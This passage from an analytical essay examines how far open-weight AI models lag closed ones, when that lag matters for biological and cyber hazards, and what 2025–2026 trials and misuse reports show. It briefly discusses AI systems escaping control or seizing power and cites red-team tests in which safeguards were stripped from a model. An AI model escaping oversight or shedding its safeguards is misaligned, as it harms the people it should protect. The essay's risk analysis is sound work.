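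Open models also seem to lag further behind on longer tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* (2026) that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic's models are closed, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the range results are consistent with it. Epoch AI found a similar lag, about seven months, when it tested how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA products.

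The lag may also be longer than it looks, because closed developers don't always release their best models and the true frontier may be ahead of what outsiders can test. On the other hand, AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models. A determined user with the weights could, which would make the real lag a little shorter.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The evidence that the lag is shrinking comes mainly from AISI, which measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Those tests were internal, and the 2026 figure comes from two models. Later measurements don't continue the trend. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a cyber version of its index, on which the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The most recent figures are from December, when the machine learning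 researcher Sebastian Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind earlier closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

| Measurement | Open models covered | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, internal tests | January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
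| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, April to June 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

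These figures show no clear trend. Each organisation uses its own tasks and counting method, so comparisons are most useful within a single series, and the two longest series trend in different directions.

Trends in how far open models lag can easily mislead. In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, whose company Doubleword published *Prediction* (2026), plotted the lag on one popular index. It had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and he extended the line until it reached zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted the result, so he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, Raschka's best open model was still three months behind.

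In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis say they think it is a mistake to compare all models on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Models from a later era may all do well on it, so the gap seems to close for reasons unrelated to the models people care about now.

The lag could also grow. By late November 2026 the US government had tightened the rules for Asian data centres that rent out advanced chips, Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases for lack of computing power, and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimates a lag of up to nine months if such measures work. This is speculation in a news report rather than a measurement, but the report does show that the lag depends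 on the supply of chips, access to stronger models' outputs, and companies choosing to publish their models.

The difference in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guesses that the model is about six months behind. He writes that open models trail closed ones by fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If closed models improve twice as fast, a six-month lag covers twice as much progress.

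### What a steady lag delays

The most reasonable reading is a roughly steady lag of three to eight months, with the cyber figures mostly between four and seven. A steady lag may sound reassuring, since the open models never catch up. But for the yearly hazard, a fixed level of danger matters more than the distance to the leader. Write F(t) for the best closed capability on date t and L for the lag. The best open capability is then

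O(t) = F(t − L)

If closed models cross a danger threshold on date T, open models cross it on T + L, where L is the lag between them. The same is true of every later threshold. A longer lag delays these crossings but doesn't prevent them.

Postponement has some value. In the earlier invented case, where spreading access doubles the yearly hazard every two years, making the lag permanently six months longer would lower the hazard on any given date by about 16% (2 to the power of −0.25 is 0.84). The hazard would still double every two years. Only a lag that kept growing would slow the rise. To stop it, the lag would have to grow by a month every month, which would mean that open models had stopped improving.

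The formula assumes that open developers can copy each advance in about the same time, but the largest jumps may take longer. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and says its lag estimate can't predict whether open models will reproduce them. With a lag of four to seven months, open equivalents would have arrived between August and November. Kimi K3 was well short of that level in July. GLM-5.3 probably was too in August. Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind, which makes it level with the closed frontier of early 2026 if Epoch counted back from the model's release. A longer lag would still only delay open equivalents, unless developers decide not to publish them or somebody stops them.

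### From the data centre to the desktop

Downloading a model doesn't help much without a machine that can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open-weight models ever released, according to Axios in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, the weights alone need 2.8 terabytes of fast memory. An Nvidia H200, one of the data-centre chips on which CAISI ran GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights would fill about 20 of them. That is far beyond a home computer but well within the means of a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group.

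Most people would use a hosted model rather than buy the chips to run one. The Manhattan Institute notes in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that any company with servers can offer an open model to its customers, and that competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Hosts can turn away suspicious customers, but they have much less control than a closed developer, because those customers can try another host or rent chips and run the model privately.

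The hardware barrier also falls over time, as developers fit the same capability into smaller models. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 came out two months later with 320 billion and went on to lead the open models on Epoch AI's cyber index. At one byte per parameter, the older model needs six H200s and the newer one three. This is one company's progress over one summer, so it may not be typical.

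In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer gaming graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less. A capability that first appears in a closed model may therefore reach data centres everywhere after about half a year, and home computers roughly half a year after that. The finding is more than a year old and rests on benchmarks, which may overstate how well small models handle long tasks like the simulated attack. If the finding still holds, people will be able to run these models on their own computers without an account, and no hosting company could notice what they ask the models to do.

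## Whether the leaders stay ahead, and when that matters

Someone who can run last year's best model on a home computer is still a year behind the leaders. Whether that delay protects anyone depends on what they want to do with the model.

Some harms require only a fixed level of AI capability. If a system can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, a better system in another laboratory doesn't make that pathogen less infectious. The hazard can therefore grow as more actors reach that level, even if the leaders stay ahead. Other harms require the attacker to have an advantage over the defenders. If a bank's security staff use the best available models to find and repair weaknesses, an attacker using last year's model may find nothing that the staff haven't already repaired. This kind of *relative danger* need not grow as old capabilities spread.

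A fixed-threshold danger from open models starts when the best open capability, O(t), passes some level X. A relative danger depends on how far O(t) is below the best closed capability, F(t), provided that defenders use the closed models.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of open-weight releases, similarly distinguishes the "capability moat", the gap between privileged and poorly resourced actors, from the total capability of all actors. Its example is the low-cost drone in Ukraine. The initial advantage eroded once both sides had drones, but cheap attacks forced expensive countermeasures. So a release can narrow the moat and still raise total risk. The moat can also stay just as wide while the danger from everyone behind the leaders grows.

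### A thousand dollars against growing budgets

Can someone with a small budget ever catch up with the leaders? Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6x a year. They used a scaling law in which a model's prediction error L depends only on the computation C that goes into training:

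L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the error that remains however large C becomes. Both developers benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4x a year) and better algorithms (2.8x), so even the small developer's effective computation grows 3.92x a year. The leader's grows 14x. If both start with C₀ operations, the gap between their errors after t years is

gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

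At the paper's assumed price, $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations. With that as C₀, the formula gives these values for the part of the error that more computation could remove:

| Years since $1,000 was a leading budget | Leader's spending | Small developer's removable error | Leader's removable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
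| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap between the leader and a small developer widens at first because the leader's extra money buys large improvements. It narrows later because the leader has almost no removable error left, while the small developer keeps improving without spending more.

The gap is widest at

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg)] / (α × ln g_i)

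where g_h, g_alg and g_i are the yearly growth factors of hardware, algorithms and the leader's spending, and α is the exponent 0.155. The result is about 3.3 years. (The paper calls this the inflection time, though it is the gap's maximum.) C₀ drops out of the formula, so the answer is the same for any budget, counted from the year when that budget was among the largest. Gundlach and colleagues date the $1,000 budget to 2017, which puts its widest gap around 2020. The exponent matters a lot, however. An older estimate of 0.057 delays the peak to nine or ten years.

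People who only want to run a model catch up sooner. If running costs fall tenfold, the same money runs a model ten times as large, which takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. The leaders' advantage lasts longer on tasks with many steps that must all succeed, such as a long cyberattack. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes five in a row only 33% of the time, so small differences in accuracy per step still matter.

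### What the data say so far

Gundlach and colleagues had little data to test their prediction. They compared the best models costing 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens with the best models at any price, and the gap on MMLU-Pro narrowed quickly. But this comparison fixes the price of running a model, not the budget for training it. When they used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for the training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow. They call these data inconclusive. Developers often distil small models or train them for longer, so size is a poor guide to training cost. The theory also predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will be widest around 2027, so a gap still growing in 2025 doesn't refute it.

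More recent evidence of narrowing comes from LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53% and its advantage over the 50th-ranked model fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. With a 100-point lead, a model wins about 64% of votes against the lower-ranked model.

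This doesn't test the effect of a fixed budget either. The company in tenth place may have greatly increased its spending, and the gap between first and tenth place shrinks when more companies compete. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, where progress came mainly from the models that used the most computation and small models showed little sign of improvement.

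Gundlach and colleagues discuss the theory's limits. It covers models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Models trained by trial and error, or on data they generate themselves, may learn skills that this text doesn't contain, and nobody knows whether the same formula applies to them. Two models with nearly the same average error can also differ greatly in a skill such as arithmetic, which accounts for only a small share of all text. In a contest, an opponent can search for the skills in which a model is weak, so a developer with exponentially more computation might keep pulling ahead, at least until both sides approach perfect play.

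### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later, three of the same researchers and two new lead authors published *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shows that the catch-up result depends on how people measure capability. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, developers with small budgets always catch up in the long run, because their scores rise towards the same limit as the leader's, though the leader gets near it first.

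They describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants the highest success rate on the work done between checks. That rate can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will see less and less difference between a cheap model and a leading one. The other wants the agent to handle the longest possible task with a tolerable error rate. Task length has no maximum, so this engineer will always want the leading model.

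Their appendix illustrates this with measurements from METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. A leader and a developer on a constant budget start level in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and the length of task on which the leader succeeds half the time doubles every seven months. Their formulas give:

| Date | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, constant budget | Task length at 50% success, leader | Task length at 50% success, constant budget |
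|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 51% | 29% | 1 hour | 22 minutes |
| March 2030 | 99% | 87% | 400 hours | 9.5 hours |
| March 2035 | over 99.9% | 99% | 150,000 hours | 250 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the gap peaks at about 34 percentage points in autumn 2026 and then almost vanishes. Measured by task length, the leader's advantage grows from three times to about 600 times. Both results come from the same trend, and Fogelson and colleagues call them stylised estimates rather than forecasts. The trend has already changed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives METR's doubling time since late 2024 as about 4.2 months.

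The constant-budget developer in this example follows the leader's path at 55% of the leader's speed, so it reaches in year ten what the leader reached halfway through year six. Its lag grows by more than five months every year, whereas the lag of open models, whose developers can also raise their spending, is roughly steady. The constant-budget developer still eventually passes every level that the leader has passed.

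If a measure of capability has no maximum, the leader's advantage can grow or shrink, depending on whether the measure rises faster or slower than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. This is easier to understand by counting digits. When two amounts of computation grow exponentially at different rates, the larger one ends up with a constant multiple of the smaller one's digits, about 1.8 times as many with these growth rates. If capability rises by one point for every extra digit, the gap grows forever. If it rises by one point only when the number of digits doubles, from 20 to 40 and then to 80, having 1.8 times as many digits is always worth the same fraction of a point, so the gap stays constant. If capability rises still more slowly, the small developer catches up. (The theorem also requires the measure to grow in a reasonably regular way.) Doubling the number of digits takes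 an enormous increase in computation, so the leader stays ahead on any unbounded measure that improves at an ordinary pace.

Chess engines can be measured against each other or against people. They may keep getting stronger as computation grows by many orders of magnitude, and a large engine will beat a small one. But an engine on a cheap smartphone can already beat any human champion, so the best engine no longer gives an advantage to someone who wants to beat people.

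The same distinction may apply to attackers and defenders. An attacker with unlimited attempts may gain little when a model's success rate improves from 99% to 99.99%. A defender who faces 10,000 attacks a year would let through 100 at the lower rate and one at the higher. Defenders may therefore keep benefiting from the leaders' extra reliability long after attackers have stopped needing it.

Fogelson and colleagues add that leaders may pull further ahead for years before any convergence. Secret methods would delay convergence, but a small developer would still catch up on bounded measures unless shared progress stopped altogether.

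### One threshold or a succession of them

A danger threshold is the point at which a system gives enough help to cause a harm, and improvement beyond it adds little. Fogelson and colleagues list possible examples, including reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps of making a weapon. If they are right, developers with small budgets will eventually have systems with these capabilities.

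The following inference about the yearly hazard does not appear in either paper. If, for a single capability threshold, each actor's chance of attempting misuse, the chance that an attempt works and the strength of defences all stay constant, the hazard rises as more actors pass the threshold. It levels off once everyone who might ever misuse the capability has it. That level could be high, and the hazard could keep rising if cheaper computing lets each actor try more often.

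If new thresholds keep appearing, the climb repeats. Pilz and colleagues sketch the first part of this process, in which large developers reach a dangerous capability X, then a second one, Y, while smaller developers are still catching up on X. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each threshold adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly hazard over four years:

| | Hazard after 20 years | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years | Hazard after 50 years | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
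|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0.3% | 5% | 0.3% | 13% |
| A new threshold every five years | 1.2% | 12% | 3% | 53% |

The second row is based on the assumption that each new threshold is as bad as the last and that the dangers add up. Later thresholds could be worse, or their dangers could overlap with existing ones. But anyone who expects the hazard to level off has to explain why new dangers will stop appearing.

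New thresholds might stop appearing if AI reached a performance ceiling, a point beyond which more computation hardly helps. But Pilz and colleagues point out that small developers would then catch up with the leaders, and safety would depend on whether the capability naturally favours attack or defence. The leaders would therefore lose their advantage against relative dangers. Without a ceiling, they keep that advantage, but the progress that maintains it also takes them across the next threshold.

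Developers' safety policies mostly describe thresholds in fixed terms, but one important exception depends on what is already public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy whose threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is help that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The help must also go beyond what publicly available research and tools already offer. Once an open model gives the same help, the next closed model may fall below the threshold on a literal reading because it adds nothing, even though the danger remains.

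### Pathogens and networks

Pathogen design is close to a pure fixed-threshold danger. Someone who releases a pathogen only has to make something that spreads and kills before people can respond, even if others have better models. Better models could help develop treatments, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this advantage is reliable. They write that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

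The leaders may not be the first to develop a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same period. At the price Gundlach and colleagues assume, the final training run would cost $1,000, excluding staff and failed experiments. If a similarly small, specialised model were enough to design a pathogen, a lead in general-purpose AI would give no warning.

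According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, general models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. If the danger threshold were expert knowledge, the spread of models at the 2024 level would matter a great deal, and the later gains would add little to the hazard. But answering questions is only part of making a weapon, so the real threshold may be higher.

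The skill needed to break into a network depends on how well it is defended. Many organisations run old software and have nobody watching for intruders, so attacking them takes only a fixed level of skill. AISI tests models on two simulated networks that are similar in that nobody defends them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. AISI concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended business systems once it has access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

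A model that has fallen behind the frontier can still harm weakly defended targets. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* reports that the security company XBOW thought GLM-5.2 would have counted as another Mythos if it had come out six months sooner. A company that repaired its systems in those six months is safer, but one that did nothing faces the same danger as if GLM-5.2 had been the best model in the world.

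Well-defended networks are closer to the bank example. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that attackers may always benefit from more speed, more targets and a greater ability to adapt to active defenders. Current tests provide little information about any of the three. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that evaluations probably now need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost far more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

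Defenders also need time to deploy their better models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, describes attackers as free to use new capabilities opportunistically, while defenders must first meet safety, governance and assurance requirements. If open models are six months behind the leading models and a power company takes nine months to approve a new security tool, attackers can use a new capability three months before the company can. When the danger depends on attackers' capabilities relative to defenders', the defenders' useful lead is open models' lag minus the time defenders need to deploy, which may be negative for slow organisations.

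### A six-month lead against a takeover

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the lag to argue that open models add little to the risk of AI systems seizing power. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects this to continue. He writes that if developers get their closed models under control while open ones remain dangerous, the closed models will have six months to warn people, prepare and plan a strategy. He thinks the defenders will still have the advantage after that.

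This is a sensible argument about a relative danger, since a system that wants to take over has to defeat everyone who would stop it, including people with better systems. It also helps that having an open model doesn't make someone a leading developer. Alexander recalls that critics in 2016 of OpenAI's original plan to be open assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could improve it. Today most users of an open model lack the computing power to do that.

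The argument depends on the closed models being safe, but Alexander himself says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, or make its goals reliably match what people want. If the leading models are the ones that escape control, their lead makes matters worse. The argument also requires someone to notice the danger during the six months, and Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available. Finally, the safe systems must be able to stop the unsafe ones. Fogelson and colleagues note that if a single misaligned system at the frontier is enough for catastrophe, the risk depends on the worst system anyone can get, however good the average is.

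Alexander doesn't extend the argument to human misuse, which accounts for most fixed-threshold dangers. He expects governments to ban open models after a first, smaller disaster in which criminals use them to cause billions of dollars of damage. He is more worried about bioterrorism but expects a warning there too, because he thinks AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective.

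The main weakness in his argument, as Alexander acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no attack between the twofold and the thousandfold stage. If someone attempts an attack every two years on average, and AI takes a year to get from one stage to the other, the chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to alarm governments. That may be true, but a government that bans open models after a wave of hacking can only prevent new releases. The ban comes too late if a model already on people's computers can design a pathogen.

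## From access to harm: what the record shows

A model that can design a pathogen leads to a catastrophe only if someone who has it uses it that way, on purpose or by mistake. In the simplest case, N actors each have the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and none of them affects the others. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p combines all the factors of the yearly hazard except the number of actors. If p is 0.1%, an invented figure, the formula gives:

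| Actors | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Average number of catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5 |

At first the hazard grows almost in proportion to the number of actors. But thousands of microbiologists already know how to grow dangerous microbes, and they don't cause five catastrophes a year, so each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, p, must be far below 0.1%. The formula is useful only if new actors resemble earlier ones, which they often don't.

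Later entrants may be less careful. Suppose 50 cautious developers each have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, which makes the hazard 0.5%. If 50 more join and cut corners to catch up, with a 0.1% chance each, the number of developers doubles but the hazard rises to 5.4%.

Few people want to kill on a mass scale, and many of them are bad at it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed. It killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin, far fewer than it had hoped. Such groups also seek out new weapons, so they don't gain access at random. If they are among the first thousand people to download a model, the hazard jumps early and the next million downloads add little. If incompetence has held them back, a model that supplies the missing skill could raise the hazard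 even if no more people want to do harm.

Some failures happen to every user at once, so wider use does not make them more likely. Suppose the only danger is a hidden flaw in one popular model, with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster everywhere the model runs. The hazard is then 0.1% whether 5 organisations use the model or 5,000, though the disaster would probably be worse with 5,000.

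### When one optimist is enough

Actors can also cause harm while trying to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member estimates what the step is worth to everybody, and the estimate equals the true value V plus a random error. If V is negative, nobody should act. But a member whose error is large enough will think V is positive and go ahead. If F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is

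P = 1 − F(−V)^N

The earlier formula applies here, with p now the chance of a misjudgement. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four members and 97% with 20. The group's average estimate may be accurate, but the outcome depends on its most optimistic member. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it earlier, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two in 1859 and thought they could do little harm.

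Releasing an open-weight model partly resembles this case, since one developer can do it and nobody can undo it. But developers also release models for commercial reasons, which makes a harmful release more likely than the formula implies. On the other hand, they read the same safety tests, so their errors are correlated and one developer is less likely to disagree with all the others.

A developer about to release a model can reduce the problem by asking why nobody else has released one like it, and treating their restraint as evidence against release. In one version of the mathematical model, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when its estimate of V is above 1, instead of above 0. With V at −1, this cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse does not affect all agents. But to choose the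 right threshold, each actor must know roughly how many others could take the same step, and that number becomes harder to estimate as training gets cheaper.

Bostrom and colleagues advise deferring to the group, but they find it unclear whether such deference would have done more good than harm in the past, because dissenters and whistleblowers brought about much progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Past dissenters could also rarely do irreversible harm to everyone, so their record is a poor guide to decisions that could do such harm.

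### If bombs had been easy to make

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers people who do intend harm. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation. Sooner or later, some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, as part of an extortion plot, or just to see what would happen. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

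When many people have the means to cause great harm, even a very small chance that any one of them will do so matters. Suppose one person in a hundred million would destroy a city in a given year if they had the means. If a million people have the means, the world loses a city about once a century. If all eight billion do, it loses 80 cities a year.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless states gain much stronger powers of preventive policing and global governance. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

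The more damage an attack does, the less easy it has to be to put the world in this position. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. A model that helps such a team would therefore be much more dangerous in biology than in most other fields, even if it reached the same number of people.

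The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He was sceptical of the wider claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on, writing that he had "yet to see anyone show a data series displaying such a trend". Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a past trend, since an easily made bomb would have changed everything within a few years. But anyone who claims that such a trend has already begun needs data, and two histories might provide some.

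### Bombs, DNA and the missing attacks

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do. The number stayed low even after the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it in the late 1970s. Even with that knowledge, a country still needed several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom also gives some of the credit to treaties and other efforts against proliferation.

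A trained AI model is a file that people can copy, so there is no close equivalent of enriched uranium to limit its spread. Making a pathogen still takes laboratory work and materials, but an attack on a computer network needs little beyond computing power.

The nuclear hazard also depended more on the two superpowers than on the number of nuclear states. The United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all of the roughly 70,000 warheads that existed in 1986, and one war between them could have been catastrophic. Stopping a tenth or twentieth country from getting the bomb would not have removed that danger.

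Synthetic DNA is a closer parallel to AI because its price did collapse. Around 2000, a made-to-order gene cost several dollars per base, the unit of the genetic code, and today it costs well under a dollar. In 2002 scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from pieces of DNA bought by mail order. There has been no known attack with a synthesised virus since then. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who did not need cheap DNA.

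Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* reports that terrorists after the attacks of September 2001 experimented only with crude chemical and biological weapons that killed few people. The article contrasts this with the fears that helped lead the United States into the Iraq war. It also warns that the danger may not stay low, because AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists make pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not.

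The lack of attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if cheap DNA made an attack fifty times as likely, raising the expected rate from one every 10,000 years to one every 200, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing none in twenty years. The history does suggest that a fall in the price of one ingredient need not lead to visible harm while other ingredients, such as laboratory skill, remain scarce. AI might be different if it can supply that skill.

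### Can AI replace laboratory skill?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

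The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks in sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. Of participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group got that far. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

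The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, though it is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

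The participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project, which made their job easier than a criminal's. But they also couldn't study at home, get help from anyone or carry on after eight weeks, as a criminal could. The results apply to models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how wars among smaller powers affect the dangers of AI, notes that recent research suggests a greater biological risk than earlier studies found.

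Without AI, about one novice in fifteen completed a simplified version of the work using only the internet. If that rate is typical, a lack of skill may protect the world less than the difficulty of getting equipment and materials, or the small number of people who want to try.

### How people misused AI in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned the accounts and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Developers can't see what people do with open models on private machines, so their disclosures give only a minimum for total misuse, and much more information about closed models than about open ones.

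Some of the best evidence comes from people who used AI for violence. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich 2026, republished by Homeland Security News Wire) describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. They had used leading AI systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn how to turn drones into weapons. "AI gives you accuracy," a former commander told Juelich. She also writes that the Houthis in Yemen used Anthropic's coding tool to write guidance software for a rocket, instead of using a human engineer. None of these cases was a mass-casualty attack of the kind that AI safety experts warn about.

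Tests of what models will tell a would-be terrorist have produced more alarming results. In November, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, Juelich reports. The British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Removing the safeguards from one of Meta's small open models cut its score from 97 to about 3.

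But this benchmark measures what a model provides, "not whether a person could act on it". Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. Juelich's interviews suggest that investigators can find such evidence by asking the people involved.

Many terrorism researchers expect gradual change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the last decade, according to the summary of the study in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). These methods are cheap and reliable, and testing new ones gives the police more chances to discover a plot. Homeland Security News Wire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change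 Terrorist Threats?* also finds limited evidence that AI has made terrorists much more capable.

Boko Haram's use of AI fits this view fairly well, since its former members mostly described using AI to get better at things the group already did. Such improvements can help a group kill many people without raising the chance of a catastrophe much. They could still raise it if a group that learns to rely on AI for bombs later turns to it for something worse.

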